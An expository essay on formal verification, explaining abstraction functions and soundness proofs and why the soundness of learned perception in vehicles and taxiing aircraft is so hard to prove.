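# Learned perception as an abstraction function without a soundness proof

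## Abstraction functions and what a proof of soundness requires

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement, for instance that a program never divides by zero or that an aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Most real systems have too many states to check one by one, so engineers reason about a simplified, abstract model in which a single description such as "positive" or "far away" stands for many states of the real system. A proof that the model is safe applies to the real system only if the abstraction is sound, which means roughly that the model allows everything the real system can do. For ordinary programs, engineers can often prove soundness too.

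Some cars and aircraft now get their simplified descriptions from a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. The network takes in a camera image and outputs a description such as "pedestrian ahead" or "2 metres left of centre", which the rest of the system acts on. The network serves as an abstraction function but has no soundness proof, and there is an argument that no such proof is possible because the physical world has no formal description to start from. Readers need a fairly exact idea of what a soundness proof contains to judge that argument and the substitutes researchers have used for the proof.

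### The signs of integers

In a simple example, the concrete states, meaning the full states of a system before any simplification, are the integers. The abstract states are the descriptions "negative", "zero", "positive" and "any sign". The abstraction function α maps each concrete state to the abstract state that describes it, so α(2) = positive and α(−5) = negative. The concretisation function γ maps each abstract state to the set of concrete states it stands for, so γ(positive) = {1, 2, 3, …} and γ(any sign) is the set of all integers.

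α extends from single integers to sets of them: the abstraction of a set is the narrowest description that covers every member. Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, uses a richer list of signs that includes "zero or positive" and "not zero". Four of the descriptions on that list cover the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, namely "positive", "zero or positive", "not zero" and "any sign", and α picks "positive", the narrowest. For every set P of integers,

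P ⊆ γ(α(P)).

Abstracting a set and then concretising the result never loses a member, but it usually adds some, in this case 2, 4, 6 and the other even numbers. A description that includes everything that occurs, and possibly some things that never do, is an over-approximation. It is more precise when it includes fewer of these extras.

To analyse a program by signs alone, one needs a rule for each arithmetic operation. The rule "positive plus negative is any sign" is sound, since no sum can fall outside the set of all integers. The rule "positive plus negative is positive" agrees with plenty of cases, 5 + (−2) and 100 + (−1) among them, but 2 + (−5) = −3 refutes it. One counterexample is enough, because a sound rule must hold for every pair. With ⊕ for addition on signs, the requirement is that for all abstract states a and b

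{m + n : m ∈ γ(a), n ∈ γ(b)} ⊆ γ(a ⊕ b).

The same condition applies to any operation f and its abstract counterpart f♯. For every concrete state s that the abstract value a represents, f(s) must lie in γ(f♯(a)).

A rule that always answers "any sign" satisfies this condition but is useless. To get the most precise sound rule, we compute the exact set of results and apply α to it. Cousot derives rules for subtraction this way. For "negative minus zero-or-positive", the possible results are all values of m − n with m < 0 and n ≥ 0. These are exactly the negative integers, so the rule gives "negative". A proof checker can verify each line of such a calculation.

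In early work, the computer scientist Michel Sintzoff postulated sign rules with only two descriptions, "pos" for zero and above and "neg" for below zero. One rule was neg × pos = neg, but −1 × 0 is 0, which is "pos" in this scheme. Cousot (2024) recalls finding this error and others in the early literature when he and Radhia Cousot already had a general correctness proof for their own method. They wanted to prove that an analysis was correct "rather than postulating" it.

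A soundness proof also applies only to the concrete states it assumes. Cousot's subtraction rules are correctly derived for mathematical integers, but they are wrong for a computer's fixed-size integers, where a result too large for the available bits wraps round to a different value. For example, Java's absolute-value function computes −x for a negative input x, and it returns a negative number when x is the smallest integer the type can hold.

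### Systems that move from state to state

Programs and vehicles change over time, so a model of them needs steps as well as states. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, set out when such a model is a sound copy. Write s → s′ when the concrete system can pass from s to s′ in one step. Then two conditions must hold:

- if the concrete system can start in s, the model can start in α(s);
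- if s → s′ in the concrete system, then α(s) → α(s′) in the model.

In short, every concrete step must have a matching abstract step. The model may contain further steps without becoming unsound.

A car rolls towards a parked lorry. The concrete state is the gap in metres, which starts at 100 and shrinks by 5 with each step. Let α map any gap above 20 metres to "far" and any other gap to "near". The safety requirement is that the car is never near. The first fifteen steps, down to 25 metres, go from far to far. The sixteenth, from 25 to 20, goes from far to near, and later steps go from near to near. A sound model must therefore contain far → far, far → near and near → near.

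If the model leaves out the transition far → near, the car starts far and can only stay far. A model checker, a program that searches all the runs of such a model, will correctly report that "near" is unreachable in the model. But the real car hits the lorry four steps after becoming near. Fifteen of its first sixteen steps fit the faulty model, so an engineer who built the model from a handful of recorded steps could easily have missed the step from far to near.

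If an exhaustive search of the model finds no run ending in an abstract state that covers a dangerous one, the real system has no dangerous run either. Suppose it had a run s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ ending in a dangerous state. By the two conditions, α(s₀) → α(s₁) → … → α(sₙ) would be a run of the model ending in an abstract state that covers a dangerous one, which the search would have found. Clarke and colleagues prove that a large class of requirements, those about what holds on every run, carry over in this way. Requirements that some run exists, such as "the car can reach the depot", do not, because the abstraction may have added the run that meets them.

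Those additions also cause false alarms. Urban (2025), in the lecture course *Abstract Interpretation*, illustrates this with a shopping bill. The items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, for a total of $75.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives a total of $90. Relying on the rounded total would make a shopper with $80 put something back unnecessarily, but it would never leave a shopper short of money at the till.

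The car can also produce a false alarm. If its controller halts it at once when the gap is 40 metres or less, the real car stops at 40 and is never near. An engineer might model the controller and the motion separately. A far car may be driving, for instance at 100 metres, and a far car that is driving may become near, for instance from 25 metres. Together, these two true statements allow the step far → near, so the model checker raises an alarm about something this car cannot do. A finer abstraction that splits "far" at 40 metres removes the false alarm. Above 40 the car drives, and one step leaves it more than 35 metres away; between 20 and 40 it stands still. No step from either region leads to "near", so the proof succeeds. An imprecise model takes more work, and the proof may never succeed if the model is bad enough, but the imprecision does not make the checker miss a danger.

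Building the most precise model can be as hard as analysing the original system, so Clarke and colleagues accept some imprecision. They abstract a program's basic operations one at a time, directly from its text, and prove that the assembled model still contains every step that soundness requires. To check a circuit design that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, they replaced one factor and the output with their remainders modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. The product of those five numbers is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values that 16 bits can hold, so the remainders together determine the output exactly. The verification took slightly under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, while the same check on the unabstracted design was impractical.

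### What every soundness proof uses

The abstraction function entered program proofs with Hoare's *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972), though Hoare credited the substance to earlier authors. A programmer would like to think of a stored table as a mathematical mapping, while the machine holds it as bitmaps and file blocks. *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, summarises the method, in which α maps each stored value to the abstract value it represents. Under this method, one proves for each operation that updating the storage and then applying α gives the same result as applying α and then doing the abstract operation. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the general theory of paired maps α and γ from which the sign example comes. In 1994 Clarke and colleagues combined abstraction with model checking, using a map from program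 states to abstract states that serves as α.

Proofs in all of these traditions start from a formal concrete domain, a mathematical definition of the concrete states and of what the system does in them. That definition can be hard to supply. Hoare called the validity of his method "a fairly obvious theorem", and the method came into wide use. But according to Tennent's *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages*, nobody could prove the theorem rigorously for realistic programming languages, because one combination of language features lacked a satisfactory mathematical meaning.

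The proofs also use a defined α, which maps each concrete state to the abstract state that describes it. This mapping must be fixed in advance and independently of the analysis. Otherwise, no one could check the condition "α(s) → α(s′)".

Last, the reasoning must cover all concrete states, whether by algebra, induction or exhaustive search. Testing covers only some of them. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an online primer, classifies methods that explore only the start of each run as incorrect, because an error may occur later.

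A neural network can still be a sound abstraction. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use a network as the abstract model and prove it sound. Their concrete system is a differential equation, ds/dt = f(s), over a bounded region of states. They train a network N to imitate f on sample points. A solver then searches the whole region symbolically, rather than by sampling, for a state where f(s) and N(s) differ by more than a chosen bound ε. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and repeat the process. If it proves that no such state exists, the network plus an arbitrary disturbance of size up to ε contains every trajectory of the original equation, and safety carries over by the argument given above for runs. The proof is complete even though the network is learned, because f is a formula that the solver can work on.

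### An aircraft on a taxiway

Much of the research on verifying learned perception uses one example, an aircraft that steers itself along the centreline of a taxiway or runway by camera. Boeing developed an experimental system that does this with a network called TaxiNet. The version examined in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) has a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement for that version was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal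 and colleagues, 2023) uses looser limits, allowing a cross-track error of up to 8 metres, beyond which the aircraft has left the taxiway, and a heading error of up to 35 degrees.

The position and heading do not determine the image. The same position looks different at noon and at dusk, or on wet tarmac. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) both deal with this by making the sensor a function of two things, the state and the environment. In a common notation:

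| Symbol | Meaning | In the taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| s | world state | cross-track error p and heading error θ |
| e | surroundings | light, weather, skid marks, distance along the runway |
| c | observation process | the camera and everything that affects its picture |
| x = c(s, e) | image | one camera frame |
| h | perception network | TaxiNet |
| h(x) | reported symbol or estimate | where the network places the aircraft |
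| α(s) | intended abstraction | the description that a correct report would give |

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) defines α by dividing the cross-track error into five bands and the heading error into three. The cross-track bands have boundaries at 1.6 and 4.8 metres on either side of the line and outer limits at 8 metres, and the heading bands have boundaries near 11.67 degrees on either side. This gives fifteen abstract states, plus an error state for an aircraft beyond the outer limits. Two aircraft pointing straight ahead share an abstract state if one is 2 metres off the line and the other is 4.5 metres off it on the same side.

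The report feeds back into the world. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the motion of a taxiing Cessna over a short time Δt as

p ← p + vΔt sin θ,  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, 5 metres per second, L is the distance between front and back wheels, 5 metres, and φ is the steering angle. The steering law is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with angles in degrees, and the controller applies it to the network's estimates of p and θ, since it has no access to the true values. With p = 2 and θ = 0 the right command is −1.48 degrees, back towards the line. If the network places the aircraft 2 metres off on the wrong side, the command is +1.48 degrees and the aircraft turns away from the line. The next image then comes from a worse position. This cycle of sensing, acting and sensing again is the closed loop.

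Katz and colleagues analyse the loop in much the same way as the car and the lorry. They divide the range of p and θ into small cells, compute every steering angle that the controller could command in each cell, and use those angles to find the cells that the aircraft could enter next. A starting cell is guaranteed safe if no chain of cells from it leads off the runway. If some chain does, the result is inconclusive, because over-approximation may have added that chain. The images come from a second trained network that generates pictures from states, and the guarantee covers only the pictures that this network can produce.

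They needed that substitute because nobody has written down an equation for c, which turns a position on a real taxiway, in whatever light and weather, into an image. The equations of motion and the steering law, by contrast, each fit on a line. The network h is also a formula, though a very long one. The TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each.

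## What is being abstracted when a network does the perceiving

The phrase "learned perception abstracts the world" can refer to the network alone, to the camera and network together, or to the whole cycle of sensing and acting. Soundness means something different in each case, and readers can easily mistake a proof about one for a proof about another.

### The network, the camera and the loop

For the network alone, the concrete states are images, and h maps each image to a symbol. Everything here has a formal definition, but soundness in the sense of the sign example is trivial. Let γ(a) be the set of images to which the network gives the symbol a. Then every image x lies in γ(h(x)) for any network, even one with random weights. Soundness tests the network only if someone separately specifies which images should count as "pedestrian ahead".

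The camera and the network together form a map from the world to reports, h(c(s, e)). The concrete states are now positions of aircraft, cars and people. One state can produce many different images, and no network is exact, so it would be too strict to demand a single right report for each state. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh and colleagues instead use a function M that gives a set of permitted reports. M abstracts the perception system if

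h(c(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for all s and e.

Their M may also vary with the surroundings e, whereas here one set has to cover all surroundings. For an aircraft 2 metres left of the centreline, M(s) might contain every estimate from 1.5 to 2.5 metres left. An estimate that is half a metre off at dusk then satisfies the condition, but a single estimate of 2 metres right on a wet evening violates it.

Two extreme choices of M always satisfy the condition. If M contains only the network's actual report for each state and surroundings, it is as opaque as the network and doesn't help in a proof. If M(s) contains every possible report, it is sound for any network, but nobody could prove much about a controller that might receive any report. Perception contracts, which a later section covers, are sets chosen between these extremes.

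For the loop, we abstract the system's motion. If g is the controller and f is the equations of motion, the real system moves from s to f(s, g(h(c(s, e)))). The abstract loop may move from s to f(s, g(z)) for any report z in M(s). The abstract loop is sound if it includes every run of the real loop. Hsieh and colleagues show that this follows directly when M meets the condition above, because M(s) then contains the network's actual report. A safety proof for the abstract loop therefore covers the real loop, provided f and g describe the vehicle and its controller correctly.

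The converse does not hold, because a loop can behave correctly on wrong reports. The Cessna that is 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead needs a steering command of −1.48 degrees. Suppose the network reports that the aircraft is exactly on the line with a heading error of 3.36 degrees. Both numbers are wrong, but the steering law still gives −1.48 degrees and the aircraft moves as it should. A model of the loop can therefore remain sound even though the report lies outside any reasonable M(s). For this reason, some researchers build models of the whole loop from recorded runs and do not check individual reports.

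*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) takes this view of road vehicles. Detecting an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not change what a car's safety rules require it to do, so the paper does not count missing the object as a sensing failure. This is sensible for one car with one set of rules, but whether perception is correct then depends on the controller. An error that was harmless can become dangerous when engineers install a new controller.

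### An α that somebody intends

In the example of the car and the lorry, α mapped every gap above 20 metres to "far". Classical work stipulates α, so this threshold cannot be wrong. An engineer who chose 30 metres would get a different model, perhaps a more useful one, but would still have to prove that the model's steps are sound.

Now suppose that a camera and a network classify whether the lorry is far. The engineer still intends the threshold for "far" to be 20 metres, and α(s) still expresses that intention. But the network learned from examples, and in fog it may output "far" at 18 metres. The engineer has to establish that the model contains every step the car can take when the outputs are correct, and separately that the network computes α, because the first result doesn't rule out errors like the one in fog.

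Defining "far" as whatever the network reports as far does not avoid the problem. It makes the network right by definition, but nobody knows which gaps the new "far" covers, so nobody can list the steps that a sound model must contain. The requirement that the car is never near also stops being about the distance to the lorry.

Bembenek and Murray (2024) make a similar point with arithmetic in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*. A network reads two handwritten digits, and an ordinary program adds them. It is easy to prove that the program's output is at least as large as either of its inputs, since neither is negative. If the network reads the digits correctly, the output is therefore at least as large as either handwritten digit. If it misreads them, the proof guarantees only that the output is at least as large as either "perceived" digit.

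A proof about "pedestrian ahead" has the same limitation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats compatible meanings between the network and the specification as fundamental to any meaningful guarantee. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) observes that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while individual pixels carry too little meaning. It proposes reasoning at a level in between, using structured descriptions such as a graph of the objects in a scene and their relations. A proof could use such a graph, but its objects would still be the ones the network perceived, which may not match those in the scene.

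### Missed obstacles and phantom obstacles

Some wrong reports do more damage than others. Suppose a detector reports "obstacle" or "clear", and a controller brakes on "obstacle" and drives on "clear". The car must never collide, and for now the road contains only the car and whatever stands in front of it. Let M(s) = {obstacle} when something is within the range where the car must brake, and M(s) = {obstacle, clear} when the road is empty.

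This M permits phantom obstacles, which are reports of "obstacle" on an empty road. The abstract loop therefore includes runs in which the car brakes unnecessarily. None of these runs ends in a collision, so the safety proof still succeeds. However, the model is less precise. It also includes a run in which the car detects phantoms forever and never moves, so nobody can use the model to prove that the car reaches its destination.

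If the detector misses a real obstacle, its report lies outside M(s). The real car then drives on towards the obstacle, a step the abstract loop does not contain, so the proof of "no collision" no longer applies to this car. An engineer could restore soundness by adding "clear" to M(s) for states with an obstacle, but the abstract loop would then contain a crash and the proof would fail.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safety-critical miss as a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as harmless, and a safety-critical ghost as a harmless situation that it classifies as dangerous. A camera might miss an object in bad weather, while a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might detect an object that isn't there because of reflections from particles in the air. The paper counts both as mistakes that lead to unsafe behaviour.

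If the state s also includes a second car following closely at motorway speed, braking for a phantom obstacle can cause a collision, so a permitted set of {obstacle, clear} no longer supports the proof. Whether a phantom obstacle reduces precision or safety depends on the requirement and on what the model includes. A model without the following car would not capture this danger.

Drivers have reported this kind of accident. Carrier Management (2022), a trade magazine for insurers, quotes a Honda owner who reported that their car "came to a complete stop on the interstate" and was hit from behind, injuring two people. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that year based on 278 complaints about Hondas braking with nothing in their path, and warned that sudden slowing makes a rear-end impact more likely. By April 2024 the investigation covered around 3 million cars. Carrier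 Management (2024) reported a total of 2,876 complaints, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. In July 2026, however, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, a driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The system may have missed the obstacles, but the cause is still undetermined. All of these figures concern complete vehicles, and none of them is enough to establish that a neural network made the error.

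### Right answers from wrong symbols

Bembenek and Murray show why a car that stops whenever it should may still rely on a network that produces the wrong symbols. They study networks whose symbols feed into an ordinary program, and they assume a ground-truth map that gives the intended symbol for every input. Usually nobody can write this map down, but designers often know what they mean by it. For handwritten digits, it maps an image of a 3 to the number 3.

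Let q be the program, and let x = c(s, e) be an image whose intended symbol is α(s). In the notation used here, the system is

- symbol-correct on x if h(x) = α(s);
- output-correct on x if q(h(x)) is the right final answer.

If q is correct, symbol correctness implies output correctness, but the reverse does not hold. If the network reads a handwritten 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, a program that adds them still returns 8, the right answer. As with the Cessna's steering command, the program maps several symbols to the same output, so the output doesn't show which symbol it received. The mistake causes a wrong answer when someone reuses the network with a program that subtracts, because the system then returns 4 − 4 = 0 instead of 3 − 5 = −2.

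Their more extreme example uses exclusive or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the network reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Handwritten bits | Reported bits | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is correct even though every symbol is wrong. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every case. Bembenek and Murray conclude that training on outputs alone cannot, in general, guarantee correct symbols. For some programs, even knowing the correct output for every input is not enough to be certain that the symbols are correct, whatever the network's design, training method or accuracy.

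The result covers only some programs. For many others, Bembenek and Murray expect correct outputs to be better evidence of correct symbols. The result also assumes that the network receives no information about the intended symbols, which rules out prior training on labelled symbols. Developers of lane-keeping networks have such labels (images paired with the vehicle's true position), so the theorem does not apply to training that uses them. It is still relevant when someone then judges the network only by how well the vehicle drives.

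Researchers call these errors reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines them as cases where a system gives accurate outputs that obey its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. Its main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two produces the right action every time, even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. An ambulance on an emergency call, however, may cross red lights. If it relies on this network, it mistakes pedestrians on the road for a red light and does not stop for them.

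Shortcuts also undermine formal verification. An engineer might want to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, and might let the trained network define "pedestrian". If the network uses that symbol for red lights, the proof can be valid but show only that the vehicle stops for red lights. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler failure. A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P then Q" by never reporting P, so a detector that misses every pedestrian satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

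### Ruling out shortcuts

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on the program, the training data and the kinds of error the network can make. For exclusive or, Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts. The output stays right as long as the network maps each matching pair of bits to a matching pair and each differing pair to a differing pair. That leaves two choices for each of the four possible pairs, or 2⁴ = 16 maps, one of which is the intended map.

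If the same reader processes each bit separately, the only shortcut that still gives correct answers for exclusive or is swapping 0 and 1 throughout. For addition, no shortcut gets every sum right. Let r(d) be the number that the reader reports for the digit d, and show it two images of the same digit. A correct sum requires r(d) + r(d) = 2d, so r(d) = d. This rules out the earlier misreading of 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, since 3 + 3 = 6 forces the reader to report 3 correctly. The same test can't identify a bit under exclusive or, because two equal bits give 0 whether they are 0s or 1s.

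The argument holds only with the right training examples. If the only examples are the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets both right. The input must also come in separate pieces, as two digits do. A dashcam picture does not come with the pedestrian and the traffic light already separated.

Two results from 2025 give more general conditions. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem by He and Li that a task is learnable from outputs if and only if a set of constraints derived from it has a unique solution. If there are several solutions, even infinite data cannot identify the intended symbols. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) proves that a network that assigns probabilities to symbols and fits the outputs perfectly has learned the intended symbols if two conditions hold. The first is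 that no shortcut exists among the maps that assign one definite set of predicted symbols to each combination of true symbols. The second is that spreading probability across symbols with different outputs never makes the program's output as confident as choosing one of them would.

This guarantee is weaker than soundness. It assumes that each image determines the intended symbols, but that assumption fails when a van completely hides a pedestrian. The image may be identical to one with nobody behind the van, so h has to return the same symbols for both. The theorem also covers only images that the training distribution can produce, except for a set of probability zero, but the condition on M has to hold for every state and environment in which the vehicle will operate, including any missing from the training data.

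Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check for shortcuts before training starts. One of their examples has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each of which must get a different label. The rules are that the labels for 0 and 3 sum to 3 and that the labels for 1 and 2 also sum to 3. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. If someone then fixes the label of the 1, the label of the 2 follows, and two assignments remain. (The paper gives four, which is the number left if images may share a label.)

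One test for shortcuts is whether swapping two labels in a valid assignment gives another valid one. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task free of shortcuts allows no such swap, but they also construct a task that allows no such swap and still has shortcuts, because its labels can rotate among three or more values. Their search program determines whether a given set of rules allows shortcuts by finding every valid assignment. The general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The analysis also treats all images of a digit as one unit, so it can show that the rules force the right name onto each group of images, but not that the network sorts every image into the right group.

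The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. This can be expensive, and in the worst case it takes labels for every combination of symbols, since a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies, including direct labels, extra tasks and restrictions on the network's design. Several prevent all shortcuts on variants of digit addition. Researchers tested four of the ten, including direct labels, on a set of real driving images, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts.

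## The argument that soundness cannot be proved

A formal verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that for a car with learned perception it is hard even to write these inputs down. Their example is an emergency braking system whose camera and network must tell vehicles and pedestrians from other objects. Difficulties of this kind lead to an argument that nobody can prove such perception sound. It has four premises:

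1. Soundness is a claim about every state: h(c(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for all s and e.
2. A proof needs formal definitions of the states and surroundings, of the observation process c, and of the intended abstraction α, around which the engineer chooses M.
3. For an open scene such as a public road, at least one of these definitions is missing.
4. A finite set of labelled images does not entail a claim about every state.

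Premises 1 to 3 rule out a proof from definitions, and premise 4 rules out inferring soundness from test results. Therefore, nobody can prove soundness with what is now available, although a particular network might still be sound.

### Does soundness have to cover every state?

Premise 1 still applies to a car that doesn't have to cope with everything, such as one restricted to dry motorways in daylight. The restriction rules out some states, but infinitely many remain, and soundness is a claim about all of them. The engineer also needs formal definitions of "dry" and "daylight", and some way to keep the car out of other conditions.

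Asking only for a sound loop, which can tolerate some wrong reports, doesn't help because that claim still covers all s and e and still involves the camera. An engineer could drop "every" and claim only that errors are rare. That may well be a better goal, but it is a weaker claim than soundness.

### How exact must the definitions be?

Premise 2 is too strong, because a proof can use an over-approximation. Let C(s) be a set that contains every image the camera could produce in state s, and possibly others. If h(x) ∈ M(s) for every x in C(s), the network is sound, and the proof doesn't need an equation for c. Seshia and colleagues accept that verification can be sound when the model of the environment is over-approximate and not very detailed.

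C(s) is hard to choose. The set of all images is certainly wide enough and takes no knowledge of cameras to choose, but M(s) must then contain every report the network ever gives, whatever the state. An M that wide is of little use in a safety proof.

To get a useful proof, the engineer must leave some images out of C(s). They might assert that a camera facing a pedestrian 10 metres away never produces a picture of an empty road. This is a claim about the physical world, and if it is wrong, the proof does not cover the real car. For urban traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect over-approximate models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Premise 2 therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a proof needs either the definitions or justified over-approximations that are narrow enough to be useful.

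### The scene and the camera

The scene consists of the states s and the surroundings e. Verification of a control system often includes an explicit model of the environment, which makes the proof's assumptions visible, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains. Modelling the environment of a device driver is manageable because it can affect the driver only through a well-defined interface, but a street has no such interface. Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible to define all the variables precisely, and that even the number of road users present is considerably uncertain, let alone what they intend to do. For example, a model with variables only for cars, cyclists and pedestrians cannot represent a mattress that has fallen off a lorry.

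An engineer could add a catch-all variable, "other object", that can have any shape and motion. The state could then represent the mattress as an obstacle. But an object that may be anything may also look like anything, including a stretch of empty road, so C(s) becomes nearly as wide as the set of all images. A better reply to premise 3 is to close the scene. In a warehouse where someone controls what enters, a complete list of objects may be feasible, so the premise, which is about open scenes, may be false there.

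The observation process c is also missing. The physics of light is well understood, but its equations give c only after someone has described the scene in full, including the shape and reflectance of every surface, the position of every light and the dirt on the lens. Computer graphics can produce convincing pictures, but it also starts from a description of the scene.

A rendered image that looks real to people may also differ from a real one enough to change the network's output. Seshia and colleagues point to research in which small changes to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, made a network misclassify it. So a network could be right on every rendered image and still be wrong on the real ones. Researchers have nevertheless written exact camera models for simple scenes and trained networks to imitate cameras in more complicated ones.

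### What counts as a pedestrian

Defining α requires saying which things count as pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries two conditions. Under the first, which is meant to be sufficient, anything that stands upright and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. Under the second, which is meant to be necessary, a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. The first condition admits a mannequin and excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a sign. The second admits dustbins and excludes a person on stilts.

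Better wording would not solve the whole problem. To check the first condition against an image, a computer needs definitions of "leg", "torso" and "head" in terms of pixels, and these are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". The paper calls this the grounding problem. A program could instead fit a jointed wire-frame of the body to the image, but the method the paper cites for this still learns part of its model from examples.

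Many engineers let labelled data define terms such as "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", excludes wheelchair users, and concludes that the data set must count as part of the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also describes training data as an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one. A data set fixes α only for the images in it, and labelling rules differ between data sets.

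Data sets differ in how they label things that look like people, such as mannequins and reflections. For *CityPersons* (2017), Zhang, Benenson and Schiele had annotators label people in 5,000 street images. The annotators marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as "ignore regions", where a detector's score is the same whether or not it reports a pedestrian. They also marked groups as ignore regions when nobody could tell the members apart. The data set has 13,172 ignore regions and 35,016 people. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) puts posters and reflections in a separate class. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for following people through a video, lists mannequins and reflections as distractors. It counts cyclists as targets, whereas *CityPersons* leaves them out of the pedestrian score.

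The data sets also differ in how they treat people who are mostly hidden. Partial occlusion is common. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) reports that over 70% of pedestrians in the Caltech driving data are partly hidden in at least one frame. *PANDA* (2020), a set of very high-resolution crowd scenes, ignores people who are more than 80% hidden. The EuroCity annotators kept such people, estimated the full extent of their bodies and labelled them "strong occlusion". The usual score on Zhang and colleagues' data counts only people who are at most 35% hidden.

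In the notation used here, an ignore region sets M(s) = {pedestrian, no pedestrian}, so either report is allowed. If the object is a mannequin on an otherwise empty road, the worst result is unnecessary braking. But the detector may also report "no pedestrian" for a real person who is 85% hidden behind a parked car, and the car then drives on. These rules are reasonable for comparing detectors, but a safety proof would need different ones.

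The best objection to this part of premise 3 is that the car may not need the concept. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system, for instance that the car keeps a minimum distance from any object. They think such a specification should be straightforward to write. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a software toolkit that takes this approach, testing perception inside the closed loop against a requirement on the whole system.

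This works for requirements that do not mention pedestrians. Some do, because a planner may have to leave more room for a pedestrian, whose next move is hard to predict, than for a rolling barrel. Even a requirement about "any object" refers to real objects at real distances, which the car observes through its camera. The objection removes the need to define "pedestrian" in some cases, but the proof still leaves out the scene and the camera.

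### What labelled images can establish

Suppose a network is right on every image in a test set, and we alter it to give a wrong answer on just one other image that the camera could produce. The altered network passes the same tests but is unsound, so the test results alone cannot distinguish it from a sound one. A test set leaves out almost all possible images. Seshia and colleagues consider colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, of which there are 256^1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits.

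It is fair to object that real networks are not altered in this way and usually treat similar images alike. Suppose a verifier proves that the reported symbol stays the same when every colour value in a tested image moves by up to 8 of its 256 levels. Each test then covers a whole block of images, and finitely many blocks could cover everything the camera produces. This reasoning is valid, but it needs two more facts:

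- every image the camera can produce lies in one of the blocks;
- the intended symbol is the same throughout each block.

The first claim is about c and the second is about α, so both require the missing definitions. An engineer could avoid the first claim by covering all possible images with blocks, but each block spans only 17 levels of each colour value, so this would take 16 blocks per value and 16^1,800,000 tests in total. Labelled data can support a claim about how often the network errs, given assumptions about how the data were collected, but that is again weaker than soundness.

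### Four meanings of "cannot be proved"

People who say that soundness "cannot be proved" may mean that the question is undecidable, that a proof would take too much work, that a premise is missing, or that the claim is false. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

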